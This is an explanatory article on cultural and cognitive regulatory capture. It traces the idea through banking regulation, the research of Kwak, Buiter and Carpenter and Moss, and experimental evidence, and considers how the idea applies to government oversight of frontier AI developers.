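# Cultural and Cognitive Capture in Frontier AI Policy

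## What cultural and cognitive capture mean

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The best-known forms work through money and jobs. In cultural or cognitive capture, officials come to see the world much as the industry does and favour it in good faith, without either inducement. Economists and lawyers developed the idea mainly to explain why bank regulators had so often sided with banks before and during the 2008 financial crisis. It now comes up in debates about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) because governments learn much of what they know about these models from the few companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

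### A rule made during a lawsuit

Barbara Smiley, a Californian with two Citibank credit cards, sued the bank in 1992 over its late fees. She argued that California did not allow the fees, although South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card business, did. The case depended on whether a late fee counted as "interest." An 1864 statute lets a national bank charge customers in any state the interest that its home state permits, so if late fees were interest, California's rules did not apply.

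In March 1995, while the case was on appeal, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, proposed a regulation that defined interest to include late fees. It adopted the regulation in February 1996. In the Supreme Court, more than twenty states backed Smiley and about fifteen backed Citibank. The American Bankers Association also backed Citibank, as did the OCC itself in the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States and the Comptroller of the Currency*.

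The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the bank in *Smiley v. Citibank (South Dakota), N.A.* (1996). Under the rule of deference then in force, the justices asked only whether the agency's reading of the statute was reasonable, not whether it was the best one. They knew that litigation, including Smiley's own suit, had prompted the regulation, but thought this irrelevant because the OCC had followed the normal process of public notice and comment.

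The OCC's position was more defensible than it first appears. Citibank had already won in two California courts before the agency proposed anything, and New Jersey's supreme court then decided the same question the other way, so there was real uncertainty to settle. A 1964 letter from the Comptroller had excluded late charges from "interest", but the U.S. Supreme Court found it too informal to count as policy. There was also a respectable policy argument for the OCC's position. Kwak (2014), who opens *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* with the case, is critical of that position, but he grants that a bank free of fifty sets of fee rules may be able to lend more cheaply, and that a bank unable to charge late payers will recover the money from all borrowers through higher interest. He also allows that the OCC may have reached its view simply by reading the statute.

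In 2003 the OCC proposed two more rules to override state law and received over 2,700 comment letters. The great majority of those that were not form letters opposed the rules, but the agency kept the core of the rules anyway. The OCC repeatedly sided with its banks and could give a defensible reason for doing so.

### Material capture and its limits

The standard theory of such behaviour comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, whose 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation" treated regulation as something an industry acquires for its own benefit. When a government keeps new competitors out of a market or holds prices up, each established firm gains a lot, while each customer loses a little and seldom organises. The firms can therefore offer politicians more than the customers can.

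Material capture works through money, jobs, budgets or political pressure. Bribery is the crudest route, but an agency may also depend on fees from the firms it supervises, legislators with industry backing may put pressure on it, or an official may hope for a better-paid job in the industry. In banking, for example, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings institutions and collected fees from them, seems to have attracted "customers" by promising light regulation. It let one of them, IndyMac, backdate a capital injection so that the bank looked sounder than it was.

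After 2008, people on the left and the right blamed capture for the crisis. Carpenter and Moss (2014), who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the book that includes Kwak's chapter, complained that the evidence was often thin. The material theory only partly fitted the banking record. Four federal agencies had relaxed the capital requirements for complex securities, and the Securities and Exchange Commission had let the big investment banks use internal models to calculate how much capital they held. Many of the officials had no visible payoff, and they defended these policies to critics at the time as good for the public. Kwak was puzzled by how regulators could have been so wrong, and so regularly in the direction that suited the banks.

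Stigler's theory also differs from the banks' case in what firms want. His firms seek regulation to keep out rivals, whereas the banks mostly wanted less regulation. In *Conclusion*, the book's last chapter, Moss and Carpenter suspect that industry pressure to weaken or remove rules is now much more common than pressure to create them. They also doubt whether the wholly captured regulator of Stigler's theory exists.

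### From Jackson Hole to "cultural capture"

The best-known early statement of the alternative came from Willem Buiter, an economist at the London School of Economics who had helped set interest rates at the Bank of England. He had been using the phrase "cognitive regulatory capture" for some time, according to *Buiter Provokes Wrath at Jackson Hole* (2008), a post on the finance blog Naked Capitalism, but it caught on after he presented it to central bankers at their annual meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2008.

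In *Central banks and financial crises*, Buiter (2008) reviewed the US Federal Reserve's emergency measures of the previous year and repeatedly found terms that were oddly generous to Wall Street. When the Fed lent to securities dealers against assets that were hard to price, it accepted a valuation from the clearing bank that acted as the dealer's own agent. The European Central Bank, by contrast, set such values itself. The Fed had also cut its main interest rate by 3.25 percentage points, including a cut of 0.75 points at an unscheduled meeting in January 2008, when the only news Buiter could find was a fall in share prices and the fear it caused. He thought that better options had been available and that the Fed could have recognised them at the time.

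Buiter thought the Fed had passed them over because "the Fed listens to Wall Street and believes what it hears". In his account, the people in charge had ended up "internalising, as if by osmosis, the objectives, interests and perception of reality" of the firms they supervised, without anyone being bought, blackmailed or bribed. He cited Stigler but preferred an explanation from social psychology and the behaviour of small groups. He also offered a rough comparison of the three central banks he studied. Only the Fed supervised banks, and he thought this was probably why it had done the most to encourage future recklessness.

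The interest-rate evidence is weaker than Buiter's tone suggests, and he partly admits this. Falling share prices make households poorer, discourage investment and can signal worse to come, so a central bank with no special regard for Wall Street would also cut rates when the market drops. Buiter had to show that the Fed had cut by more than these effects could justify. That is a matter of judgement, and later events weakened his case. Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, the day after the date on his revised paper, and in hindsight the Fed's alarm in January looks less excessive. His point about valuations holds up better because it does not depend on how bad the crisis turned out to be. He concluded only that capture of the Fed was consistent with the observed facts.

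Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice chairman of the Fed, defended the Fed at the same session. The Atlanta Fed's Macroblog post *Deep questions from Jackson Hole* (2008) described his reply as witty and as forthright as the attack. He told the story of a Dutch boy who notices a leak in a dike, decides that plugging it would only reward the shoddy builders, walks on and drowns with the rest of the town. Buiter thanked him in print for demonstrating that one can be "both extremely funny and quite wrong on the substance". The story is a good answer to the charge that the Fed's rescues would encourage bad behaviour later, but it leaves open where the Fed had got its idea of how serious the danger was.

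Buiter later restated the idea more plainly in the Atlanta Fed's *An interview with Willem Buiter, chief economist, Citigroup* (2013). He said that, through social and other contact, regulators absorb the views and fears of the firms they oversee, and the firms' sense of what can and should be done, and lose some or all of their capacity for independent judgement.

Others had similar ideas. Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's Financial Services Authority, used "cognitive capture" in a November 2010 interview with the US commission investigating the financial crisis. According to James Kwak, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, Turner meant the habit of solving problems together with a bank instead of enforcing existing rules. This usefully extends the idea of capture to include working routines as well as opinions. Earlier that year, Kwak and the economist Simon Johnson had published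 *13 Bankers*, a book about Wall Street's political power. They argued that belief in the social value of unfettered finance had become a form of "cultural capital" and that people adopted it partly because it conferred prestige.

Kwak's 2014 chapter called the whole phenomenon "cultural capture". It is cultural because it works through "shared but not explicitly stated understandings about the world", and capture because it can produce the same results as material capture. Kwak is concerned with the extra influence that comes from contact itself, through shared identity, status and personal relationships. He does not object to a lobbyist persuading an official with argument and evidence. Buiter's term fits the beliefs that officials end up with, while Kwak's fits the social process that produces them.

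Some related terms have different meanings. Deep capture, a term from the legal scholars Jon Hanson and David Yosifon, is influence over the assumptions of a whole society, including its officials. Social capture, Steven Davidoff's term, is influence that comes entirely from who is in officials' social circles. In information capture, a term from Wendy Wagner, firms exploit an agency's legal duty to consider every submission by flooding it with complex material, which can work even if officials have no sympathy for the industry.

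### The strict definition, and strong and weak capture

Carpenter and Moss wanted a definition that would make people prove accusations of capture. Under their definition, regulation is captured only if it moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's, does so "consistently or repeatedly", and does so because of "the intent and action of the industry itself". The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book, points out that nobody can therefore allege capture without first saying, with some precision, what the public interest required.

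Cultural capture may fail this test, as Kwak acknowledges. It would pass if an industry set out to make its regulators identify with it and succeeded so well that they adopted its idea of the public interest, which can certainly happen. But the same social pull also operates when the industry's position is one of several plausible readings of the public interest, as in Smiley, and there it may tip a decision without controlling it. The test's requirement of intent is also a problem, because a regulator may warm to a bank's lawyer simply because they went to the same law school, which no bank arranged. Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome, but he thinks the idea is worth keeping because rules that guard only against bribery and similar inducements leave other channels of influence open.

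Capture also comes in degrees. Strong capture makes a regulation harmful to the public on balance, while weak capture reduces its benefit without eliminating it. Moss and Carpenter express this arithmetically, with B as the benefits of a regulation, K as its costs and C as the loss that capture causes. The regulation is worth having if B − K is at least some minimum value, η, and capture is strong if it lowers the total so that B − K − C < η. Suppose a rule brings benefits of 100 at a cost of 60, and the minimum is zero. If capture causes a loss of 30, the public is still 10 better off and the capture is weak, but a loss of 50 would leave the public 10 worse off and make the capture strong.

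Whether capture is strong or weak depends on how valuable the rule was as well as on the size of the distortion. A small distortion of a rule barely worth having can be strong capture, while a very large distortion of an excellent rule can still be weak. The distinction is meant to guide remedies. Strong capture is a reason to scrap a regulation if nobody can repair it, while weak capture calls for repair. Moss and Carpenter think most agencies suffer from weak capture at worst.

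### Who the regulator is in frontier AI

The OCC supervises national banks, but developers of frontier models have no such supervisor, because neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a dedicated regulator that licenses their products. In frontier AI policy, the idea of capture therefore has to apply to ministers, legislators, staff in the White House and government departments, and the officials who test models for the government. Kwak wrote about agencies but noted that his concepts could extend to other parts of government, and Buiter counted politicians and judges among those whom an industry can capture.

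The two government testing bodies that matter most here are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, evaluates frontier models and works on standards for measuring what they can do. UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, studies the risks of advanced AI and tests models, some of them before public release. Both rely on developers for access to unreleased models.

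Moving the idea from bank supervisors to this wider group makes it harder to apply. Ministers and legislators may want an industry to prosper because their voters do. Moss and Carpenter describe this at the Minerals Management Service, the US offshore drilling regulator that became a standard example of capture after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Part of the pressure to favour the industry came from voters and from the elected legislators who had given the agency conflicting aims. The public interest is also harder to identify. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggested reading it from the statutes that Congress has passed, and calling it capture when special interests move policy away from the intent of those statutes. Where no licensing statute exists, there is much less text to measure a decision against. The distinction between strong and weak capture also assumes a rule whose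 benefits capture can reduce. If developers' influence stops a law from passing, the loss is whatever good that law would have done, which can't be observed.

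## How identity, status and personal ties shift a regulator's judgement

Suppose an official at a banking agency meets a lawyer who represents a Wall Street bank. They went to the same law school, the lawyer earns several times the official's salary, and their children attend the same school. Kwak uses a meeting like this to separate three influences. He argues that officials more readily accept a position from someone they see as belonging to their own group (identity), someone they look up to (status), or someone in their social circle (relationships). The three often occur together, but each can work alone. An official who thinks of herself as a civil servant and distrusts banks may still be swayed by a lawyer she sees every week at their children's school.

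Identity, status and personal ties should not sway an official who only weighs arguments or only pursues her own gain. Kwak's evidence that they do matter comes mostly from laboratory experiments, many of them with students playing for small sums. He applies the results to regulators by analogy, so much of his argument depends on how strong those results are.

### Identity

Bank supervisors spend their working lives among people much like themselves. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial agencies registered as lobbyists. Kwak argues that when so many people make the move, regulators and lobbyists are the same people at different stages of a career, and an official can easily picture herself as a lobbyist, whether or not she wants the job. She probably won't favour the banks consciously, but she will trust what they tell her a little more than what she hears from a consumer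 group, and that may be enough to change her decision on a close question.

Identity also affects judgement through how an official sees her job. The economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton have argued that people get satisfaction from behaving as they think a member of their group should. In the dispute over Citibank's late fees, an official who saw herself as a steward of efficient markets would have been receptive to the argument that uniform rules make credit cheaper, while a colleague who saw herself as the defender of ordinary borrowers might have resisted it, even if both wanted those borrowers to be better off. Before Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, no federal banking agency had consumer protection as its main task, so few people became bank regulators to protect consumers.

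Kwak writes that staff who were setting up the new bureau that year visited a large financial institution. An executive from another office introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the bureau's staff. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and named the bank regulator they worked for. Agencies keep permanent teams inside the largest banks, which helps to explain the remark. This is a single anecdote without names, and a supervisor who talks like this can still write a harsh report.

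In *Group Identity and Social Preferences* (2008), Chen and Li tested how little it takes to create a group bias. They ran 36 sessions with 566 people, mostly students at the University of Michigan. In the main version, the experimenters sorted participants into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky. Members of each group then had ten minutes in an online chat to help one another identify the artists of two more paintings. Next, everyone divided tokens between other participants. Finally, they played two-person games for money, saying what they would do with a partner from their own group and with a partner from the other.

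Chen and Li summarised these choices with a weight, w, that the deciding player B puts on the payoff of her partner A:

u_B = w·π_A + (1 − w)·π_B

Here π_A and π_B are the two payoffs and u_B is B's satisfaction with the result. When B was ahead, the estimated weight she put on her partner's payoff was 0.474 if the partner was from her own group and 0.323 if the partner was from the other. At those weights, a player who is comfortably ahead will give up 10 tokens if a partner from her own group gains a little over 11, but a partner from the other group has to gain about 21.

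In control sessions without groups, the weight was 0.427, much closer to the figure for insiders. Most of the gap therefore came from treating outsiders worse. Earnings followed the same pattern, with pairs from the same group earning only slightly more than pairs in the control sessions and mixed pairs earning clearly less. Kwak mostly discusses the favour that officials show to industry. If the laboratory result carries over to an agency, much of the harm may instead come from officials listening less sympathetically to everyone else, which would be harder to spot.

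The results on reward and punishment matter more for supervision. Participants were about 19 percentage points more likely to reward a partner from their own group for a generous move and about 13 points less likely to punish one for a harmful move. Such leniency towards misbehaviour would be a concern in a bank examiner. But the finding may not be robust, since Chen and Li report that Kendra McLeish and Robert Oxoby found the opposite in simple bargaining games, where people punished unfair offers from their own group more.

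Many participants showed no bias. In the main version, only 39 per cent treated the two kinds of partner differently. The share was 56 per cent in a version without the chat and the token-sharing. Chen and Li suggest this may be because the effect of being sorted wears off, and the games came sooner after the sorting in that version. *Groupy vs. NonGroupy Social Preferences* (2016) notes that most experiments of this kind estimate average behaviour, which can hide large differences between people. If some people are strongly partial and others hardly at all, an agency's exposure depends partly on whom it hires.

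The effect on a regulator could be stronger or weaker than in the laboratory. It could be stronger because a shared career is a closer bond than a shared taste for Klee, or weaker because regulators, unlike the students, have a duty to be impartial and superiors who read their decisions. The theory predicts that the effect will weaken when an official has a stronger identity of another kind. Kwak's example is the Environmental Protection Agency, which scholars often cite as an agency that industry has not captured. People who apply to work there probably already want to protect the environment and expect to do so against the wishes of companies.

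### Status

By the 1990s, finance had several kinds of prestige. Regulators in New York and Washington could see how much bankers earned. Films and books had made the work glamorous, even when intended as criticism. Finance had also become a branch of applied mathematics, with Nobel laureates among its leading figures. In the mid-2000s, financial firms were hiring about 40 per cent of the Princeton graduates who went straight into jobs.

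Kwak gives two reasons why status might affect an official's views. She may defer to people of higher standing, or she may adopt their ideas because holding them brings her closer to their world. He borrows an example from anthropology of a society in which people listen more to great turtle hunters on public affairs, although skill at hunting turtles is no evidence of political judgement.

His banking example concerns capital requirements, the rules on how much of its own money a bank must have to absorb losses. Under the first Basel accord, an international agreement on these rules, regulators treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as every commercial loan. Everyone knew this was wrong. The alternative was to let banks use value-at-risk models, which estimate the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one trading day in a hundred. These models had little practical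 testing, but famous economists supported the theory. An official who could not follow the mathematics had to choose between a crude rule and a sophisticated model with distinguished supporters, and choosing the model also made her look up to date.

This example fits the theory less well than the one about the turtle hunters. The economists were experts in the subject, and it is often sensible for a layperson to defer to experts. Kwak accepts that academic endorsement may be a valid sign that a theory is correct. Status distorted the decision only if officials gave the economists more credit than their evidence deserved, and the episode alone doesn't establish that.

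Experiments can separate status from expertise because the experimenter assigns the status. In a 1998 study that Kwak describes, Sheryl Ball and Catherine Eckel gave participants a trivia quiz and then named some of them "stars". Participants thought the stars had scored well, but the choice was effectively random. They then played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. Stars received higher offers. Kwak notes that people may have thought quiz winners deserved more or were more likely to reject a low offer. Under either explanation, perceived success at trivia would still have affected behaviour in an unrelated matter.

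Ball, Eckel and two co-authors later tested the effect of status in a market (*Status in Markets*, 2001). They again gave some participants higher status, by quiz score in one version and by random draw in the other. They chose the buyers' values and the sellers' costs so that supply and demand would balance at any price within a range. The higher-status side got the better deal within that range, even when everyone could see that status had been assigned at random.

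Status could affect the price because nothing else determined it, and it would presumably have had less effect in a market with only one possible price. Kwak similarly argues that people copy the ideas of those above them most in areas where it is hard to learn for oneself. A prestigious industry is therefore likely to have little influence over a question that officials can check with their own data, and more over a question such as how a new kind of security will behave in a panic.

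Conceding money to someone is different from adopting their view of the world. An experiment on charitable giving by Cagri Kumru and Lise Vesterlund provides slightly closer evidence of such adoption. They found that low-status participants tended to copy high-status participants who donated first, while copying in the other direction was less common. But copying a donation is still very different from adopting someone's theory of financial risk.

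Prestige does not always sway officials. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, one of the world's leading finance scholars, told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. The Fed's Donald Kohn and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers criticised him strongly, and the Fed did not change its policy. Rajan's credentials matched those of his critics, so academic standing cannot have been the only thing that mattered. It may carry the most weight when a scholar agrees with what officials already believe.

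### Personal ties

In November 2009 the US Treasury invited a group of finance bloggers to meet senior officials. One of them, Steve Randy Waldman, wrote afterwards that the meeting had left him more sympathetic to the officials and therefore "corrupted, a little". Kwak, who went to a similar briefing a few months later, noted that cookies were the only material benefit.

People care what others think of them, especially those they see often, and they conform more when those people are watching. Kwak cites a study of supermarket cashiers by Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti. A cashier's speed depended on how productive the colleagues behind her were, since they could watch her work, but the effect vanished if their shifts seldom overlapped. A supervisor who expects to meet the same bank executives next month is in a similar position. Even if she does not agree with them, she may soften a criticism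 or leave out a marginal one to avoid constant conflict at work.

In *Measuring Trust* (2000), Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues tested how far acquaintance affects behaviour when money is at stake. The 189 students who completed the study came from an introductory economics course at Harvard. Each student was paired with another, and the two first recorded how long they had known each other and how many friends they had in common. The experimenters then separated them and gave one, the sender, $15. They doubled whatever the sender passed on, and the recipient decided how much of the doubled sum to return. The researchers used the amount sent as a measure of trust and the share returned as a measure of trustworthiness.

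An increase of one standard deviation in the time since first meeting was associated with an extra 80 cents sent, against an average of $12.41, and a rise of about 5 percentage points in the share returned, against an average of 45.5 per cent. Mutual friends also seemed to help, but that result was not statistically significant.

These effects are modest and statistically weak. The team reports the result for the share returned as significant at the 95 per cent level, but the estimate is slightly less than twice its standard error, so it is borderline. The pairing was also not random, because students who arrived together could play together. They may have trusted each other for reasons the survey missed, and they could settle up or complain afterwards. A difference of nationality had a much larger effect than acquaintance. Recipients returned about 17 percentage points less to a sender from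 another country, which looks more like an effect of group identity than of personal ties.

Personal ties tend to favour industry because officials seldom get to know consumer advocates as well, though in principle they could. A coalition of hundreds of progressive organisations took part in the congressional debate over financial reform in 2009 and 2010, but banks and large companies were much better able to keep taking part once the agencies began to write the detailed rules. Early in 2011 Gary Gensler, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, estimated that of 475 meetings held in the previous five months, more than 90 per cent were probably with larger institutions or corporations.

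That figure measures exposure, which does not determine the outcome. Gensler, a former Goldman Sachs partner, should have been a prime candidate for all three influences, yet he was pressing for tighter derivatives rules than the big banks wanted. The imbalance also varies by field. Kwak thinks that large environmental organisations may be on a more equal footing with industry in some areas of environmental policy. At the offshore drilling regulator, by contrast, one employee said that almost all the inspectors in one Louisiana office had worked for oil companies on the same platforms, and that some had friends there whom they had known all their lives.

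### Evidence from bank supervisors

There is little field evidence of these effects. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, attributed this partly to a lack of data, such as where regulators' and lobbyists' children go to school. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, interviewed compliance officers, lawyers and former regulators in North America, Britain and Asia, and they disagreed about whether regulatory capture exists.

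The most direct test of the identity mechanism comes from the Netherlands, where about half of financial supervisors have previously worked in the industry. For *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, Veltrop and de Haan (2014) sent an anonymous survey to all supervisory staff at the Dutch central bank, where they both worked, and at the country's market conduct authority. They measured identification with the financial sector by asking supervisors how far they agreed with statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult", and measured professional identity with similar statements about being a supervisor.

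Supervisors who had worked longer in the industry identified with it more, and those who identified with it more rated their own performance lower. Both links were weak, with standardised coefficients of about 0.18 in absolute value. Through this route, an extra standard deviation of industry experience lowers self-rated performance by roughly 0.03 standard deviations (the product of the two coefficients), which is statistically detectable but tiny. Among supervisors with a strong professional identity, identifying with the industry made no difference to performance. This fits the idea from laboratory research that rival identities compete, and is probably the paper's most useful finding.

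The performance measure is the study's weak point. Because the survey was anonymous, Veltrop and de Haan could not use outside ratings, so they asked supervisors how their boss would rate them. The answers correlated only weakly (0.17) with the supervisors' formal appraisals, which were also self-reported. More seriously, the questions covered completing duties and doing expected tasks. Veltrop and de Haan describe former industry employees as more lenient towards the sector, but they did not measure leniency. A supervisor could score badly for being disorganised, or score well for approving a bank's risk model on time with little scrutiny. A single survey also cannot show whether poor performance followed from identifying with the old profession or led to it, since supervisors who feel they are doing badly may start to identify with that profession again.

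Jeffrey Cohen's 1986 study of the US Federal Communications Commission, which Veltrop and de Haan cite, avoids some of these problems because it concerns commissioners' decisions. It found that between 1955 and 1974, commissioners who had worked in the industry gave more support to its interests. The study does not show whether they had absorbed the industry's views, knew its problems better or hoped to return to it.

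Some of the most quoted evidence about the New York Fed comes from a review it requested itself. In 2009 it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. Staff told him that supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" and had been less forceful as a result, according to passages reproduced in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Lessons for Nonprofits in Organizational Culture at the NY Fed*. Examiners also said they found it demoralising when banks complained about intrusion and senior managers did not seem to back the examiners, according to CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014). Some examiners had desks inside the banks but still lacked the initiative to act on what they saw.

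Much in the Beim report fits Kwak's theory, particularly the examiners' reluctance to upset people they met every day. But the interviewees also blamed a lack of seniority and training, and Beim described a cautious bureaucracy in which layers of vetting weakened findings and staff were afraid to contradict their superiors. An examiner who keeps quiet about a problem because her manager won't support her has not adopted the bank's view, since she still knows that something is wrong. The report is therefore better evidence of deference than of changed beliefs.

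Similar complaints returned five years later, in 2014, when journalists published secret recordings by Carmen Segarra, a former New York Fed examiner who had worked on the supervision of Goldman Sachs. Nonprofit Quarterly said they showed the same cultural obstacles that Beim had described. The opening statement at a U.S. Senate hearing later that year (*Senate Hearing 113-570*) cited troubling reports from former employees as a sign that the New York Fed was back to "business as usual". The recordings and the hearing suggest that the habits persisted after the crisis, though unhappy former employees are not a representative sample of an institution's staff.

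The International Monetary Fund's Independent Evaluation Office went further than Beim and used the word capture. Its 2011 report on the Fund's performance before the crisis partly blamed groupthink and "intellectual capture" for how little warning staff had given. It also found that staff had been overly impressed by the reputation and expertise of officials in the large advanced economies. This is almost exactly Kwak's status mechanism, except that the influence came from central banks and finance ministries rather than an industry. Buiter believed that the Fed had taken its view of risk from Wall Street. If he was right, the evaluation suggests how that view could then have spread to the IMF without any further contact with bankers.

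*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses a large collection of public CVs to trace the careers of US federal and state banking regulators and compare two explanations for why banks hire them. If banks use jobs to reward leniency, fewer regulators should leave for the private sector when enforcement is strict. If banks are instead paying for knowledge of the rules, the "schooling" explanation, more should leave, because that knowledge is worth more when enforcement is strict. Movement in both directions between regulators and the private sector was higher in periods of intense enforcement, which fits the schooling explanation better.

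This evidence counts against the view that bank regulators trade lenient treatment for future jobs. Kwak's argument never depended on such a trade, and the evidence helps it slightly by weakening the main rival explanation for officials' sympathy with banks. But it does not directly support his argument, because CVs do not record what people believe. The schooling account is not wholly reassuring either, because if the industry pays for expertise in complicated rules, officials have a reason to write them.

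Together, the field studies support a milder claim than the phrase "cultural capture" suggests. The New York Fed did defer to banks, and working in an industry seems to leave people with some attachment to it. But nobody has yet shown that such an attachment, formed in a supervisor's social world, changed her beliefs and through them a particular decision.

### Where cultural capture is likelier

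Kwak names five conditions that should make this kind of influence more important:

- Industry representatives and regulators are very similar.
- The industry has a notable social purpose with which regulators can identify.
- The industry has high social, cultural or intellectual status.
- The two sides have many social connections.
- The issues are technically complex, and it is unclear who would benefit from each policy.

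Three of these describe settings where identity, status and relationships can easily influence an official. The other two, social purpose and complexity, need more explanation. A social purpose makes it more comfortable for an official to agree with the industry. An official who thinks that her job is to protect ordinary people, and also thinks that banks harm them, will feel some strain whenever she sides with a bank. If she comes to believe that free financial markets are good for ordinary people, the strain disappears. Complexity matters because an official who can't judge a proposal on its merits has to rely on how much she trusts the people making it.

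Veltrop and de Haan remark that finance meets all five of Kwak's conditions. This doesn't test the list, because Kwak wrote his chapter about finance. He also doesn't say how much of each condition is needed, or whether a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. The list is most useful as a guide to where to look for capture, including in newer technical industries such as AI.

Kwak acknowledges that people have always cared about group, rank and friendship, so these things alone cannot explain why bank regulation loosened when it did. He argues that conditions had changed. New products such as complex derivatives left officials without statutes or precedents to guide them, and proposals became harder to evaluate. Spending on lobbying had grown since the 1970s, and bankers' pay had pulled far ahead of salaries at federal agencies. He still gives cultural capture only a supporting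 role, alongside academic finance, conservative think tanks and presidents who appointed officials already committed to deregulation.

Cultural capture also matters more as the law rules out cruder ways for an industry to influence regulators. Kwak suggests that bribery, if it were legal, would be the simplest and surest method. Cultural influence may be less reliable for the industry, but it can last longer. An official who favours a firm for money would, in theory, switch sides for a better offer, but one who has adopted an idea partly because people she admires believe it may not know where it came from, and is much harder to argue out of it.

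## Telling capture from honest agreement

In 1998 Brooksley Born, who ran the US derivatives regulator, proposed that the agency consider regulating the complex contracts that banks traded privately. Larry Summers, then deputy Treasury secretary, told her that thirteen bankers in his office were predicting the worst financial crisis since the Second World War if she went ahead. The story, which Kwak (2014) repeats in *Incentives and Ideology*, rests on the memory of one of Born's aides.

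A single decision seldom reveals whether an official agrees with an industry because of capture, good evidence, an existing ideology, electoral politics or orders from above. Summers, a senior official, passed on the bankers' warning as his own, which looks like clear capture. But he also believed that lightly regulated financial markets were good for the economy, he worked for a president who agreed, and as far as he knew, the bankers could have been right.

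### Other reasons to side with an industry

Sometimes the industry has the better argument. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, complains that generations of researchers have found correlations between agencies' decisions and industry's wishes without being able to show that capture explains them. The public's interest may have coincided with the industry's, or the agency may have had good reasons to give weight to certain firms.

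The same meeting can also leave an official both better informed and more biased. *Regulatory capture and quality* presents a formal model in which capture is a shift in an official's preferences that an industry pays to bring about. Some of the industry's efforts only shift those preferences, while others also produce information that makes policy less uncertain. The chance to win the official over gives the industry a reason to supply more information, so making officials immune to capture is not always best in the model.

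Ideology is harder to separate from cultural capture, because both work through sincere belief. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak (2013) announced his chapter and wrote that the hard part had been distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology". Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve until 2006, is an example. He led a very independent agency, was popular with the public, and said repeatedly that private parties restrain financial risk better than governments do, a view he could have reached without spending time with bankers.

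However, industry can fund the promotion of an ideology. Kwak's example is a report in which the Institute of International Finance, a banking trade body, claimed that new regulations would make the US economy almost 3 per cent smaller. Carpenter and Moss accept that firms can change the intellectual climate in this way, and they require any claim of cultural capture to meet their usual definition of capture.

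Elections can produce the same pattern. Critics of the US mine safety agency see an industry that controls its regulator until an accident forces a brief show of independence. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, whose work Philip Wallach describes in the New Rambler Review, think the agency is responding to voters instead. It favours mine owners more under Republican administrations, which voters have chosen, and becomes stricter when an accident shocks the public. The offshore drilling regulator had cases of bribery, but they do not prove that corruption explains its policy, because it was also under pressure from voters.

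Officials also follow orders, and a junior official who carried out policies favorable to finance may have privately thought them foolish. The Treasury, which resisted Born in 1998 and opposed an amendment to break up the six biggest banks in 2010, answers directly to the president. Congress was hardly more hostile to finance. In 1999 the Senate voted 90 to 8, and the House 362 to 57, for the law that let commercial and investment banks combine.

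### Carpenter's standard of proof

Carpenter's answer to these ambiguities is a standard of proof, which he and Moss derive from their definition of capture. Anyone who claims that an industry has captured a regulator should:

- offer a "defeasible" model of the public interest, meaning one that other people could contest and show to be wrong
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's
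- show that the industry acted with the intent to bring about this shift, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

A statement such as "AI policy should serve humanity" would fail the requirement for a defeasible model, because no evidence could count against it. The statement "Nobody should release a frontier model until an outside body has tested whether it helps people make biological weapons" would meet the requirement, because a critic could show that the tests miss the danger or that the delay does more harm than it prevents.

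The requirement to show a shift guards against deducing a policy's true purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss trace this habit to Stigler, who wanted researchers to work this way. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Carpenter and Moss criticise a similar inference by the economist Kip Viscusi about a rule on cotton dust in factories. Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes once they complied, and concluded that they valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. But rules also survive because the public likes them or because Congress finds it hard to change anything.

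Evidence of the industry's intent is not enough to show capture either. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that as the commission aged, it would become more inclined "to take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that railroads captured the commission. It describes something very like cultural capture, but Carpenter and Moss note that it records only one interested man's prediction.

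The standard is so demanding that Carpenter and Moss struggle to name a case that meets it. The closest case they find is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled US airlines' entry into the market until Congress abolished it, but they think the evidence of effective industry action is incomplete. They admit that their test may miss real cases, but think false accusations are currently the more common error.

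### The sceptics and Kwak's reply

Wallach doubts that the concept is worth this much effort. In his view, people who allege capture don't have to show why a policy is bad, because they can dismiss anyone who defends it as a tool of the industry. He thinks Kwak's version is especially unfair because people who want tougher bank rules get a debate on the merits, while those who want looser ones are told that they are under influences they cannot see. The judge Richard Posner, who contributed to Carpenter and Moss's book, wondered whether to retire the term.

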